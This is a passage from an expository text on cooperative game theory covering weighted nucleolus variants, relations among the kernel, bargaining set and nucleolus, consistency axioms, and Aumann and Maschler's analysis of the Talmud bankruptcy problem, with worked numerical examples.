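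A group that cares about need can still use the nucleolus if it first restricts the divisions it will consider. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The nucleolus*, show that any compact and convex set contains exactly one division with the least list. (A set is convex if it includes every point between any two of its members.) The divisions that guarantee each player a minimum payment form such a set. With a minimum of 8 pallets' pay, the warehouse team would choose (14, 14, 8). With a minimum of 0.1, the three glove owners would choose (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which is outside the core. The concern for the poorest comes entirely from the minimum, which the group has to set itself.

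### Small and large coalitions

The nucleolus also treats a complaint of 10 as equally serious whether two people or ten share it. *Axiomatizations of symmetrically weighted solutions* (Kleppe, Reijnierse and Sudhölter, 2013) points out that the standard definition gives all coalitions' excesses the same importance, regardless of how many members a coalition has or who they are.

Suppose ten people can earn 200 together, an eleventh can earn nothing alone, and all eleven can earn 222. Every other coalition earns nothing. The nucleolus splits the additional 22 equally between the eleventh person and the group of ten, so the eleventh gains 11 and each of the others gains 1.1.

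The per-capita nucleolus, which Grotte introduced in 1970, divides each excess by the number of people in the coalition before ranking them. In other words, it ranks the numbers

e(S, x) / |S|

instead of e(S, x), and is otherwise the same. In this example it gives each of the eleven people a gain of 2. That seems fairer if the ten are separate people who happen to work together. If they are a single firm negotiating with a supplier, an equal split between the two parties may be more natural, and the number of people on each side may be irrelevant.

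Other versions multiply the excesses by different positive weights. Solymosi mentions a proportional nucleolus for games in which every worth is positive. It divides each excess by the coalition's worth, so a complaint of 10 counts more for a coalition that can earn 20 than for one that can earn 2,000. The same sequence of linear programs finds all these versions, with ε multiplied by |S| or v(S) in each coalition's constraint.

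For the warehouse team, the three versions divide the pay as follows:

| Version | Division | Gain from working together |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | (14.5, 14.5, 7) | 3 for player 3, and 3 for players 1 and 2 together |
| Per-capita | (15, 15, 6) | 2 for each player |
| Proportional | (15.6, 15.6, 4.8) | 20% for player 3, and 20% for players 1 and 2 together |

The gains are relative to the 4 pallets that player 3 could move alone and the 26 that the other two could move without him. Calleja and colleagues prove that the per-capita pre-nucleolus is the only weighted version that always shares an increase in v(N) equally among the players. If the whole team could move 39 pallets instead of 36, with the other worths unchanged, the per-capita version would give each player one more pallet. The standard version would give player 3 1.5 more and each of the others 0.75 more.

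Every weighted version gives a single answer that lies in the core whenever the core is not empty, so these properties do not determine the weights. Suitable weights can produce any division at which every coalition smaller than N has a negative excess. To find them, we weight each of these coalitions by 1 divided by the absolute value of its excess at that division. All the weighted excesses are then −1, and the division passes Kohlberg's test because the collection of all coalitions smaller than N is balanced. The warehouse division (19, 12, 5) is the weighted nucleolus for one such set of weights, even though players 1 and 2 contribute the same amount to every coalition.

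Kleppe and colleagues prove that weights chosen independently of the worths guarantee interchangeable players equal payoffs only if, in any given group, the weights depend solely on coalition size. This rules out the weights that produce (19, 12, 5) but allows both the standard and per-capita versions.

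## When each solution exists and when they agree

A group that wants to use one of these solutions needs to know whether that solution exists for its game and whether another would give a different answer. Two short proofs show that the nucleolus always lies in the kernel and that the kernel always lies in the bargaining set, so whenever the nucleolus exists, the other two do as well.

### From the nucleolus to the bargaining set

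Suppose x is the nucleolus but is not in the kernel. Then some player i outweighs some player j, so sᵢⱼ(x) > sⱼᵢ(x) and j gets more than v({j}). If j pays i a small amount δ, the excess of each coalition with i but not j falls by δ, the excess of each coalition with j but not i rises by δ, and all other excesses stay the same.

The largest of the falling excesses was sᵢⱼ, and the largest of the rising ones was sⱼᵢ. If δ is smaller than sᵢⱼ − sⱼᵢ, none of the rising excesses reaches sᵢⱼ. Every excess above sᵢⱼ is unchanged, and fewer coalitions now have an excess of exactly sᵢⱼ. The new list of excesses is therefore lexicographically smaller than the old one, which contradicts the assumption that x is the nucleolus.

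The kernel can be larger than the nucleolus because some improvements need more than two players. In the market with two left and two right gloves, nine coalitions have an excess of 0 at (0, 0, 1, 1), and no payment from one player to another improves the list of excesses. But if the two right-glove owners together pay the two left-glove owners until everyone has 1/2, only the four pairs with one left and one right glove still have an excess of 0.

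For the second inclusion, Iñarra and colleagues give a proof that uses the equal surpluses to construct a counter-objection. Let x be in the kernel, and suppose that player i objects against player j through a coalition C. The gains that i proposes for the members of C, including himself, add up to e(C, x). If j gets only v({j}), he can answer by working alone. Otherwise i does not outweigh j, so

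sⱼᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢⱼ(x) ≥ e(C, x).

Some coalition D with j and without i therefore has an excess at least as large as C's. Player i keeps part of e(C, x), so the gains i has promised to the players in both C and D total less than e(C, x). Player j can match those promises out of D's excess with some left over. The bargaining set can be much larger than the kernel, as it is for the warehouse team.

### When there is no imputation

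The nucleolus exists whenever there is an imputation, and the two inclusions then make the kernel and bargaining set non-empty too. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) notes that pre-imputations always exist, whereas an imputation requires v(N) to be at least the sum of the stand-alone worths. Every superadditive game meets this requirement. Grabisch and Lorenzini omit it when they write that the bargaining set is never empty. For a coalition structure other than the grand coalition, each coalition in the structure must earn at least the sum of its own members' stand-alone worths.

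Suppose two music teachers could each earn 3 alone, but would earn only 4 in total if they shared a room. No division of 4 gives each of them at least 3, so there are no imputations, and the kernel, nucleolus and bargaining set are all empty. The pre-kernel and pre-nucleolus still exist, and both give (2, 2), which is 1 less than each teacher would earn alone.

The bargaining set can also be defined without the stand-alone requirement. Iñarra and colleagues show that in a two-player game with a shortfall, this version contains every division that gives neither player more than the stand-alone worth, a property they call "both on the same boat". For the teachers, these divisions run from (1, 3) to (3, 1). None of these solutions reflects the fact that the teachers would earn 6 in total if they worked apart.

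Both proofs also depend on transferable utility. The first takes δ from one player and gives exactly δ to another, and the second adds up the gains of different people. Without a common unit, neither step has a clear meaning. Iñarra and colleagues describe the extensions of the nucleolus to games without transferable utility as "somewhat problematic". The extended kernel often fails to exist, and it does not lie inside some versions of the bargaining set.

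### Where the stable set fits

The stable set is not part of this chain. It can fail to exist in a game that has a nucleolus, as Lucas's ten-player example shows. Every stable set contains the core, so it also contains the nucleolus if the core is not empty.

If the core is empty, a stable set may not contain the nucleolus. In the majority game, the symmetric stable set F consists of the three divisions in which two players get 1/2 each, while the nucleolus is the equal split. F also shares no division with the grand coalition's bargaining set. The discriminatory set that fixes player 1's payoff at 1/3 does contain the equal split, so whether the nucleolus is included depends on which stable set is used.

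A stable set can also contain many outcomes besides those in a non-empty core, as the cartel solution does in the three-player glove market. In the job market Karmokar and Mishra studied, where outcomes can waste part of the available surplus, a stable set may include inefficient outcomes along with the core.

### Three players

Meinhardt lists several classes of games in which the pre-kernel contains only the pre-nucleolus, including all three-player games. We can see why from Kohlberg's test. For any pre-kernel division, if the coalitions with excess at least α include one with i and without j, they also include one with j and without i, because sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ.

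With three players, this is enough to make the collection balanced. Suppose it includes {1}. It must then include a coalition with player 2 but not player 1, and one with player 3 but not player 1. So it includes either {2, 3} or both {2} and {3}, and either way these coalitions and {1} partition the players. Now suppose it includes {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, it includes either {3} or both {1, 3} and {2, 3}. In the first case, {1, 2} and {3} partition the players. In the second, the three pairs are balanced with weights of 1/2. By symmetry, every coalition in the collection belongs to a balanced subcollection, and averaging the weights of these subcollections balances the whole collection. The division therefore passes Kohlberg's test, so it is the pre-nucleolus.

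With four players the argument fails. Nine coalitions have an excess of 0 at (0, 0, 1, 1), and for any two glove owners, at least one of these coalitions includes the first but not the second, and at least one includes the second but not the first. The nine coalitions are still not balanced, because raising the price of a left glove increases the total payoff of some of them and decreases that of none.

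### Convex games

In a convex game, the core is the only stable set and also equals the bargaining set, while the kernel contains only the nucleolus.

Shapley proved the result about stable sets by constructing a core division that dominates any given imputation x outside the core:

1. Find the coalition S with the largest excess per member at x, and raise each member's payoff by that amount.
2. Let the other players join S one at a time, and pay each of them what they add.

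The members of S all gain, and they can obtain their new payoffs without the other players. The new division is in the core because, under convexity, the players who join later add at least as much to S as to any smaller group within it. At the warehouse team's equal split, S is {1, 2}, with an excess of 1 per member. Players 1 and 2 therefore get 13 each, player 3 gets the 10 that he adds, and (13, 13, 10) dominates (12, 12, 12).

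*Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) restates the result by treating imputations as arguments and domination as attack. The core then consists of the arguments that no other argument attacks. In a convex game, these arguments together attack all the others.

The other two results come from *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1967). To see why the bargaining set equals the core, take an imputation x outside the core of a superadditive game. Let S be the coalition with the largest excess, choosing the one with the most members if several tie. Suppose the members of S can divide this excess so that none of them loses and, for every coalition D, the members of S in D gain at least e(D, x) in total. Then some objection to x has no reply.

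Let i be a member of S with a positive gain. Player i gives a little of this gain to each other member of S and uses the resulting offer to object against a player j outside S. To counter, j needs a coalition D that excludes i. If D includes other members of S, it cannot match their gains, which now add up to more than its excess. If D includes no members of S, it needs an excess of at least zero. But then the union of S and D would be a larger coalition with at least as large an excess as S, which contradicts the choice of S.

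We still need to show that S can divide its excess in this way. To do this, we assign each group of players the largest excess of any coalition inside it, or zero if none is positive. If the original game is convex, these amounts define another convex game, which therefore has a core, and any division in that core meets the requirement. At the warehouse team's equal split, players 1 and 2 gain 1 each. Player 3 cannot reply, because he and player 2 would lose 8 by working together.

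The reason why the kernel shrinks to the nucleolus lies in partitions. If a partition P divides the players into |P| coalitions, the average excess of these coalitions is

(Σ v(S) − v(N)) / |P|, summing over the coalitions S in P,

whatever the division. Arin and Iñarra showed in 1998 that in a convex game the coalitions with the largest excess at the nucleolus include a whole partition, or else the complements of all the coalitions in one. The same is true at every kernel division. The worths alone therefore determine how much each of these coalitions gets, and all kernel divisions must agree on it. Repeating the argument for the players inside each coalition fixes the individual payoffs.

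For the warehouse team, the partition is {1, 2} and {3}, and its average excess is −3, the same value as in the first linear program.

*On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* treats these agreements as support for the intuitive meaning of both the core and the bargaining set, and examines whether they still hold when utility is not transferable. The agreements are weak support for fairness, since all these solutions start from the same excesses. The Shapley value and the nucleolus can also differ in a convex game. For the warehouse team, they differ by a third of a pallet's pay for player 3.

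### Assignment games

The bargaining set also equals the core in every assignment game, where buyers and sellers trade in pairs. *A many-to-one job market* (2024) credits this result to a 1999 paper by Solymosi. The argument for convex games works here too, although assignment games are usually not convex. At an imputation x, the amounts, if any, that each buyer-seller pair could earn beyond their present payoffs define another assignment game. This game has a core, as every assignment game does, so the coalition with the largest excess can again divide that excess so that nobody outside has a reply.

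The argument depends on each person trading with only one partner. If a firm can hire several workers, its payoff is subtracted from the team's earnings only once, rather than once per worker, so the excesses no longer define a market of the same type. *A many-to-one job market* gives a five-player example in which the bargaining set is larger than the core and even the kernel contains a division outside the core. No example with fewer players is possible, because the bargaining set equals the core in every game with up to four players and a non-empty core.

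In any game, the bargaining set equals the core if the total, v(N), is at or above a threshold that depends on the game. Iñarra and colleagues credit this result to Izquierdo and Rafels, who found a formula for the threshold.

### Pairwise synergies

The Shapley value and the pre-nucleolus agree when all the gains from cooperation come from pairs of players. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied games in which each pair has a weight and a coalition's worth is the total weight of the pairs inside it. For example, if cities share the income from the highways connecting them, the Shapley value gives each city half the income from each of its highways.

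At this division, a coalition S gets all the income from the highways between its members and half the income from those that lead to other cities. Its excess is therefore minus half the income from the connecting highways. The cities outside S have the same connecting highways, so their excess is the same. At every division, these two excesses add up to

v(S) + v(N∖S) − v(N),

where N∖S is the coalition of players outside S. Nobody can lower one excess without raising the other. Each collection in Kohlberg's test consists of such complementary coalitions and is balanced, so the Shapley value is the pre-nucleolus. Deng and Papadimitriou also proved that if a game of this kind has a core, the Shapley value is in it.

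Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami (2005), in *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value*, found a more general condition. For each player i, the other players can be divided into two groups in various ways. The condition is that what i would contribute to one group plus what i would contribute to the other is the same for every division. Both solutions then give each player half of that player's sum. The condition allows for players who earn something alone and for pairs who work badly together. It is sufficient but not necessary, since both solutions give (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) in one four-player voting game that violates it.

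The warehouse team comes close to this form. Players 1 and 2 gain 6 by working as a pair, and player 3 and either of them gain 2. Adding these gains to the stand-alone worths of 10, 10 and 4 gives 34 pallets. If the team moved only that many, the Shapley value and the nucleolus would both give (14, 14, 6). The team moves 2 more pallets when all three work together, and the solutions differ only in how they divide the pay for those 2. The Shapley value divides it equally, while the nucleolus gives half to player 3 and a quarter to each of the others.

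Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020), in *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions*, found that pairwise synergies can describe some teams well. They trained 36 software agents in twelve teams of three, then tested every team of three on a task that required the agents to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. A model that only added up individual abilities predicted the scores of unseen teams with a mean squared error of 0.79. Adding a term for each pair reduced the error to 0.07, compared with 0.042 for a neural network with more parameters. In the game defined by the pairwise model, the Shapley value and the pre-nucleolus are the same.

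### The four example games

The four-glove market is not convex, but its core is still the only stable set. At any imputation outside the core, some left-glove owner and some right-glove owner together get less than 1. They could trade at a price that gives both of them more, and the core contains the division at that price. But in the three-player glove market, the core fixes the price of a left glove at zero, so it cannot dominate the cartel's divisions.

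The table gives each solution for the grand coalition, with t between 0 and 1.

| Game | Core | Stable sets | Bargaining set | Kernel | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority game | Empty | Many, including F and the discriminatory sets | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Glove market (three players) | (0, 0, 1) | Many, including the equal cartel (t/2, t/2, 1 − t) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) |
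| Warehouse team | Hexagon with corners such as (10, 16, 10) and (20, 12, 4) | Only the core | Same as the core | (14.5, 14.5, 7) | (14.5, 14.5, 7) | (14.67, 14.67, 6.67) |
| Four-glove market | All (t, t, 1 − t, 1 − t) | Only the core | Same as the core | Same as the core | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |

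## The argument from consistency

The Shapley value and the nucleolus divide the gains almost identically for the warehouse team but very differently for the three glove owners, so a group that wants a single answer has to choose between them. It can do so by comparing the general principles, or axioms, that each rule satisfies. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, considers axioms a better foundation for a solution than a bargaining procedure that leads to it, because such procedures are often not robust.

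The main axiom in favour of the kernel and the nucleolus is consistency. Suppose the warehouse team agrees on the nucleolus, (14.5, 14.5, 7), and player 2 treats his 14.5 as settled. Players 1 and 3 have 21.5 between them. If the rule they accepted would now give them different amounts, they have a reason to reopen the agreement. Under a consistent rule, no subgroup ever has such a reason.

### The reduced game

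Before players 1 and 3 can apply the rule again, they need to know what each could earn without the other. Davis and Maschler's answer, in their 1965 paper on the kernel, was that each of them can still hire outsiders, as long as the outsiders receive their agreed pay. For a subgroup S and a division x, the reduced game has the worths

v_S,x(S) = v(N) − x(N∖S),

v_S,x(T) = max over Q ⊆ N∖S of [v(T ∪ Q) − x(Q)], for every non-empty coalition T inside S and smaller than S.

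The subgroup as a whole has whatever remains after the outsiders receive their payoffs. A smaller coalition T can work with any set Q of outsiders, or with none. It chooses the Q that leaves it the most after giving them x(Q), and it keeps that remainder.

With player 2's pay fixed at 14.5, the worths for players 1 and 3 are as follows:

- Player 1 can earn 10 alone, or hire player 2 and keep 26 − 14.5 = 11.5. His worth is 11.5.
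- Player 3 can earn 4 alone, or hire player 2 and keep 16 − 14.5 = 1.5. His worth is 4.
- Together they have 36 − 14.5 = 21.5.

The two players therefore gain 21.5 − 11.5 − 4 = 6 by cooperating. In a two-player game the nucleolus splits this gain equally, so player 1 gets 11.5 + 3 = 14.5 and player 3 gets 4 + 3 = 7, the same payoffs as in the original game.

Some other solutions, such as the least core, fail this test. The least core contains (13, 16, 7). If player 3 takes his 7, players 1 and 2 have 29 to share, and each can earn 10 without the other. The least core of that two-player game contains only the equal split, (14.5, 14.5), so it excludes (13, 16).

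A reduced game can have no imputations even when the original game has many, as the majority game shows. At the equal split, player 3 gets 1/3 and the other two have 2/3 between them. Each of those two could also earn 2/3 without the other, by forming a coalition with player 3 and giving him 1/3. They cannot both do this at once, but the reduced game still assigns each of them a worth of 2/3. It has no imputations because the two players have only 2/3 to share. This is why the main theorems concern the pre-kernel and pre-nucleolus, which let players get less than their stand-alone worths. Here the pre-nucleolus splits the shortfall equally, so each player again gets 1/3.

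### Sobolev's theorem

In a paper published in Russian in 1975, Sobolev proved that the pre-nucleolus is the only solution with a particular set of four properties. *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) presents the theorem alongside the corresponding results for other solutions.

- Single-valuedness: the solution gives every game exactly one division.
- Anonymity: renaming the players changes nothing except the names attached to the payoffs.
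- Covariance: if all worths double, all payoffs double, and if a player brings a fixed extra amount to every coalition he joins, his payoff rises by that amount and nobody else's changes.
- Consistency, with Davis and Maschler's reduced game.

The theorem also assumes an infinite pool of possible players, from which each game draws a finite group.

When a solution gives only one division, anonymity and covariance determine how two players divide what they earn together. If we subtract from every coalition's worth what its members could earn alone, each player is worth zero alone, so the two are interchangeable and must get the same amount. Adding the stand-alone worths back gives each player i their own worth, v({i}), plus half the gain from cooperation. Game theorists call this the standard solution of a two-player game.

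Consistency then extends this rule to larger groups. If a division is consistent, any two players must divide their combined pay by the standard solution of their reduced game. In that game, player i's stand-alone worth is sᵢⱼ(x) + xᵢ, which is his threat point in Serrano's account of the kernel. The two players' gains over their threat points are equal exactly when sᵢⱼ(x) = sⱼᵢ(x), so the division must be in the pre-kernel. Without single-valuedness, anonymity no longer guarantees equal pay for interchangeable players. Even if we require equal pay as a separate axiom, we can conclude from covariance and consistency only that the division is in the pre-kernel.

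Single-valuedness does more than pick the smallest remaining solution, as Orshan and Sudhölter show in *Reconfirming the Prenucleolus*. In one of their games, four players sit in a circle. Each pair of neighbours can earn 1, all four together earn 0, and every other coalition loses 2. The pre-nucleolus gives everybody 0. Orshan and Sudhölter construct another solution that is anonymous, covariant and consistent and gives interchangeable players equal amounts. In this game it contains only (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). Players opposite each other, who are interchangeable, get the same amount, but neighbours do not. Together, the two divisions favour nobody. A solution that must contain exactly one division cannot alternate like this, so it has to give all four players the same amount, because their positions are identical.

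The proofs use the infinite pool of players to derive results for small games from larger ones. Orshan and Sudhölter give another characterisation, in which a single property, reconfirmation, replaces both consistency and single-valuedness. Suppose the solution includes a division x, and a subgroup replaces its part of x with another division that the solution includes for the subgroup's reduced game. Reconfirmation requires the resulting division to be in the solution for the whole group. Only the pre-nucleolus satisfies this property together with covariance, equal payoffs for interchangeable players and the requirement that the solution include at least one division for every game.

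Part of their proof gives every player a twin and imposes a heavy loss on any coalition that includes one twin without the other. Twins are then interchangeable and must get equal amounts. If the warehouse team had twins, each copy of players 1 and 2 would get 7.25 and each copy of player 3 would get 3.5. If the three original players could re-divide their half in two accepted ways, then by reconfirmation both would give accepted divisions of the six-player game, and at least one would give some player a different amount from his twin. The three-player game can therefore have only one accepted division.

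The mathematics is elegant, but this is a demanding argument about fairness, because three workers have to accept a division based on how the rule would treat them in larger groups that will never exist. Calleja and colleagues describe the infinite pool as crucial to this whole family of theorems, and offer a characterisation for a fixed set of players without using reduced games. For games with a non-empty core, it combines single-valuedness and covariance with a condition on shifts in the worths. The condition excludes any coalition that gets exactly its worth at every core division. If all other coalitions smaller than N could earn the same amount more, and the core remained non-empty, the division should not change. For games in general, they add a similar condition in which every coalition smaller than N gains the same amount. Such a shift raises the excesses of all these coalitions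 equally, so their ranking doesn't change. Someone who doubts that excesses are the right measure of a complaint has little reason to accept this condition.

### Peleg's theorem and the converse

Peleg (1986) characterised the pre-kernel by dropping single-valuedness and adding converse consistency. This property requires a pre-imputation to belong to the solution of the whole game if, for every pair of players, its payoffs to that pair belong to the solution of the pair's reduced game. As Iñarra and colleagues state the theorem, the pre-kernel is the only solution that always exists, distributes all of v(N), treats interchangeable players equally, and is covariant, consistent and conversely consistent.

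If a solution with these properties contains a division x, consistency means that every pair divides its combined payoff at x by the standard solution, so x is in the pre-kernel. Conversely, every pair at a pre-kernel division divides its combined payoff by the standard solution, so converse consistency means that the solution contains that division too. The solution is therefore the pre-kernel. The proof doesn't need an infinite pool of players, because it uses only the group and its subgroups.

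If a solution has converse consistency, it is enough to check a division one pair at a time, but the pre-nucleolus lacks this property. In the four-glove market, the division (0, 0, 1, 1) passes the check for every pair because it is in the kernel, but the nucleolus is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

A group that chooses the nucleolus therefore cannot verify it by checking pairs of members. Passing the test for larger subgroups doesn't identify the nucleolus either, because the core and the pre-kernel are also consistent. Meinhardt argues that an algorithm proposed in 2025 for computing the nucleolus of convex games is flawed because it does not account for this.

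### Another reduced game

The Shapley value fails Davis and Maschler's test but passes a different one. Mas-Colell and Hart (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, proposed a reduced game in which a coalition T works with all the outsiders, while the other members of the subgroup are absent. The outsiders receive what the solution would give them in that smaller group, instead of what they get in the whole group:

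v_S(T) = v(T ∪ (N∖S)) − Σ φᵢ(T ∪ (N∖S)), summing over the players i outside S.

Here φᵢ(R) is the payoff of player i when only the members of R are present.

If player 1 works with player 2 alone, they earn 26 and the Shapley value gives them 13 each, so player 1's worth is 13. If player 3 works with player 2 alone, they earn 16 and player 2 gets 11, so player 3's worth is 5. The table shows the results of both tests for both solutions when players 1 and 3 are the pair and player 2 is the outsider.

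| Reduced game | Solution | Worth of 1 | Worth of 3 | Worth of both | New division | Original division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis–Maschler | Nucleolus | 11.5 | 4 | 21.5 | (14.5, 7) | (14.5, 7) |
| Davis–Maschler | Shapley value | 11.33 | 4 | 21.33 | (14.33, 7) | (14.67, 6.67) |
| Mas-Colell–Hart | Nucleolus | 13 | 5 | 21.5 | (14.75, 6.75) | (14.5, 7) |
| Mas-Colell–Hart | Shapley value | 13 | 5 | 21.33 | (14.67, 6.67) | (14.67, 6.67) |

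The Shapley value always passes the second test because of what Mas-Colell and Hart call a potential, a function P that assigns one number to each game. They proved that only one such function makes the players' marginal contributions to P add up to the worth of the grand coalition, and those contributions are the Shapley payoffs. For the warehouse team, P is 23 when players 1 and 2 are present, 15 for either of the other pairs, and 29.67 for all three. Player 3 therefore gets 29.67 − 23 = 6.67, and each of the others gets 29.67 − 15 = 14.67. Moving to the reduced game subtracts the same amount, the outsiders' own potential, from every number, so the differences, and therefore the payoffs, stay the same.

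In Driessen's statement of their theorem, the Shapley value is the only single-valued solution that is covariant, treats interchangeable players equally and is consistent with respect to the second reduced game. Orshan showed in 1993 that equal treatment can replace anonymity in Sobolev's theorem, so the two lists of axioms differ only in the definition of the reduced game. The result for the Shapley value also has a simpler proof, which uses induction from smaller groups to larger ones and does not require an infinite pool of players.

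There are other candidates for the reduced game. Sobolev also characterised the Shapley value, using a third reduced game in which a coalition has access to the departing player with a probability that grows with the coalition's size. Player 1 could then hire player 2 half the time, and his worth would be the average of 10 and 11.33. The per-capita nucleolus has its own reduced game too. Calleja and colleagues report that every version of the nucleolus whose weights depend only on coalition size satisfies a theorem like Sobolev's, with a reduced game that depends on the weights.

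The group therefore cannot use consistency to choose among these solutions until it decides what happens to the people who leave the discussion. Davis and Maschler's version suits a firm whose outsiders have fixed contracts and will work for anybody at the same wage, while Hart and Mas-Colell's suits a partnership whose members' shares depend on who else is present. A separate argument for the Shapley value is that no member of a coalition loses when only that coalition's worth rises.

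### The core, the bargaining set and the stable set

The core passes Davis and Maschler's test and its converse. Peleg showed that these two properties determine the core if two players may choose any division that gives each at least what that player could get alone. The core and the pre-kernel thus extend different two-player rules to larger games in the same way. When the core is not empty, it also has every property in Sobolev's theorem except single-valuedness. Iñarra and colleagues conclude that in such games the choice between the core and the nucleolus depends only on whether one requires a single answer.

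The bargaining set is also consistent if we drop the requirement that each player gets at least their stand-alone worth. Iñarra and colleagues credit the proof to Aumann and Drèze (1974). They then propose a characterisation like Peleg's, in which the bargaining set is the only solution that always exists, is consistent and conversely consistent, and never gives one of two players more than their stand-alone worth while giving the other less.

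The majority game is a counterexample to this result. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), every player could do better without any given partner by forming a coalition with the third player and giving him his current payoff. Both members of each pair are therefore in the same position, and converse consistency would put the division in the bargaining set. But player 3 has a justified objection against player 1, in which player 3 offers player 2 a payoff of 0.6. The proposed proof lets player 1 respond by offering player 2 only 0.3, but the definition of a counter-objection requires him to match the 0.6.

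The proposed axioms single out a larger set than the bargaining set, namely the pre-imputations at which sᵢⱼ(x) and sⱼᵢ(x) never have opposite signs. In the majority game this set includes every imputation, while the bargaining set for the grand coalition contains only the equal split. So although the bargaining set is consistent, these axioms do not characterise it. The "consistent bargaining set" of Dutta, Ray and colleagues does not generally satisfy consistency in Davis and Maschler's sense.

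Driessen's survey has no theorem for the stable set, and the majority game shows why one would be hard to find. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), players 1 and 2 have 1 to share, but either could get 1 without the other by joining player 3, whose share is 0. Their reduced game therefore has no imputations, so their shares can't belong to a non-empty stable set of that game. The same thing happens to some pair at every imputation of the majority game, including those in its stable sets. A more basic difficulty is that consistency tests one division by asking subgroups to reconsider it, while membership in a stable set depends partly on the other divisions in the set. The problem disappears in convex games because their only stable set is the core.

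### A bankruptcy problem in the Talmud

The best-known application of consistency is to a legal puzzle about 2,000 years old. A man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors, and his estate is too small to pay them all. The Mishna, the basic text on which the discussions in the Talmud build, prescribes a division for each of three estates:

| Estate | Owed 100 | Owed 200 | Owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
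| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row looks like equal division and the last like division in proportion to the debts, but the middle row fits neither. Many later authorities rejected the passage or attributed the figures to special circumstances, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found a single rule that produces all three rows.

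Their starting point was another passage in the Mishna, in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it, the other claims half, and they receive 3/4 and 1/4. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, and they split the contested half equally. For an estate E and claims dᵢ and dⱼ, creditor i gets

(E − dⱼ)₊ + ½ [E − (E − dᵢ)₊ − (E − dⱼ)₊],

where the plus sign means that a negative amount counts as zero. The first term is what creditor j concedes, and the second is half of what both claim.

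When the estate is 200, the creditors owed 100 and 200 receive 50 and 75, or 125 together. The first creditor claims only 100 of this and concedes 25 to the second, who concedes nothing. They split the contested 100 equally, so the first gets 50 and the second gets 25 + 50 = 75. Every other pair in the table also divides its combined award this way.

Only one division of each estate can have this property. Suppose there were two. Some creditor i would get more in the second than in the first, and some creditor j would get less. We can number the divisions so that i and j together get at least as much in the second. But the garment rule never lowers anyone's award when the amount to divide increases, so j could not get less in the second.

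We can find the division by paying out the estate gradually. All three creditors share equally until the first has 50, half her claim. The other two continue to share equally until the second has 100, half of hers, and the third then receives everything until she has 150. At that point 300 has been paid out, half the total debt. For larger estates, the same procedure divides the creditors' losses, starting from full payment.

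### Why this is the nucleolus

The problem is not yet a cooperative game, because it does not specify what coalitions can earn. Aumann and Maschler let a coalition's worth be what remains after everybody else receives their full claims:

v(S) = max(0, E − d(N∖S)),

where d(N∖S) is the total owed to creditors outside S. This is what the coalition can secure without going to court. When the estate is 200, the creditors owed 200 and 300 can pay off the first and keep 100. All three together have 200, and every other coalition is worth nothing.

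The proof that the nucleolus of this game agrees with the Mishna has three steps:

1. If two creditors re-divide their combined award, their reduced game is the bankruptcy game for that award and their own two claims.
2. In a two-creditor bankruptcy game, the garment rule is the standard solution, because what the other creditor concedes is exactly what a creditor can secure alone.
3. At any division in the kernel, every pair follows the standard solution of its reduced game, and hence the garment rule. Only one division has this property, so it is the whole kernel, and the nucleolus always lies in the kernel.

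For the pair above, the third creditor's award is held fixed at 75. The second creditor can join her, pay her 75 out of the 100 they can secure, and keep 25. The first creditor can secure nothing. The first and second have 125 to share, so the second receives 25 and they split the remaining 100 equally, which again gives awards of 50 and 75. The proof depends on pairs throughout, and Aumann and Maschler acknowledge that the idea is closer to the kernel than to the nucleolus. They chose the nucleolus for their title result because it is better known and simpler.

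Despite this agreement, Aumann and Maschler do not suppose that the sages knew any game theory. They noticed that the figures matched the nucleolus before they found the explanation based on the garment rule, but they later supported that explanation with other Talmudic material. The Jerusalem Talmud, for instance, describes the second and third creditors as joining forces against the first. With an estate of 200, they jointly claim 500 against the first creditor's 100, and the garment rule gives the first creditor 50. The other two then divide the remaining 150 equally.

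The three rows fit more than one general rule. H. M. Piniles proposed another in 1861 that also fits all three, since it differs from Aumann and Maschler's only when the estate exceeds half the total debt. The evidence against it comes from the garment passage, where its shares of 5/8 and 3/8 do not match the division given. Some authorities considered that passage irrelevant to bankruptcy, because two people cannot both own the whole garment, whereas all the creditors' claims are valid.

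### Rival rules for creditors

Proportional division, the usual rule in modern law, treats every unit of debt alike. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, gave all creditors the same award, up to the amount of their claim. Most major codifiers adopted this equal-award rule, which protects small creditors. The table compares the nucleolus with these two rules and with the Shapley value of the bankruptcy game.

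| Estate | Nucleolus | Proportional | Equal awards | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓) | (16⅔, 33⅓, 50) | (33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓) | (33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓) |
| 200 | (50, 75, 75) | (33⅓, 66⅔, 100) | (66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔) | (33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓) |
| 300 | (50, 100, 150) | (50, 100, 150) | (100, 100, 100) | (50, 100, 150) |

Aumann and Maschler point out that the proportional and equal-award rules are also consistent. If some creditors pool their awards and divide the total again by the same rule, each gets the same amount as before, so a judge who used either rule could not be accused of treating small and large groups differently. Both rules also guarantee that a creditor with a larger claim never gets a smaller award or suffers a smaller loss, and that nobody's award shrinks when the estate grows.

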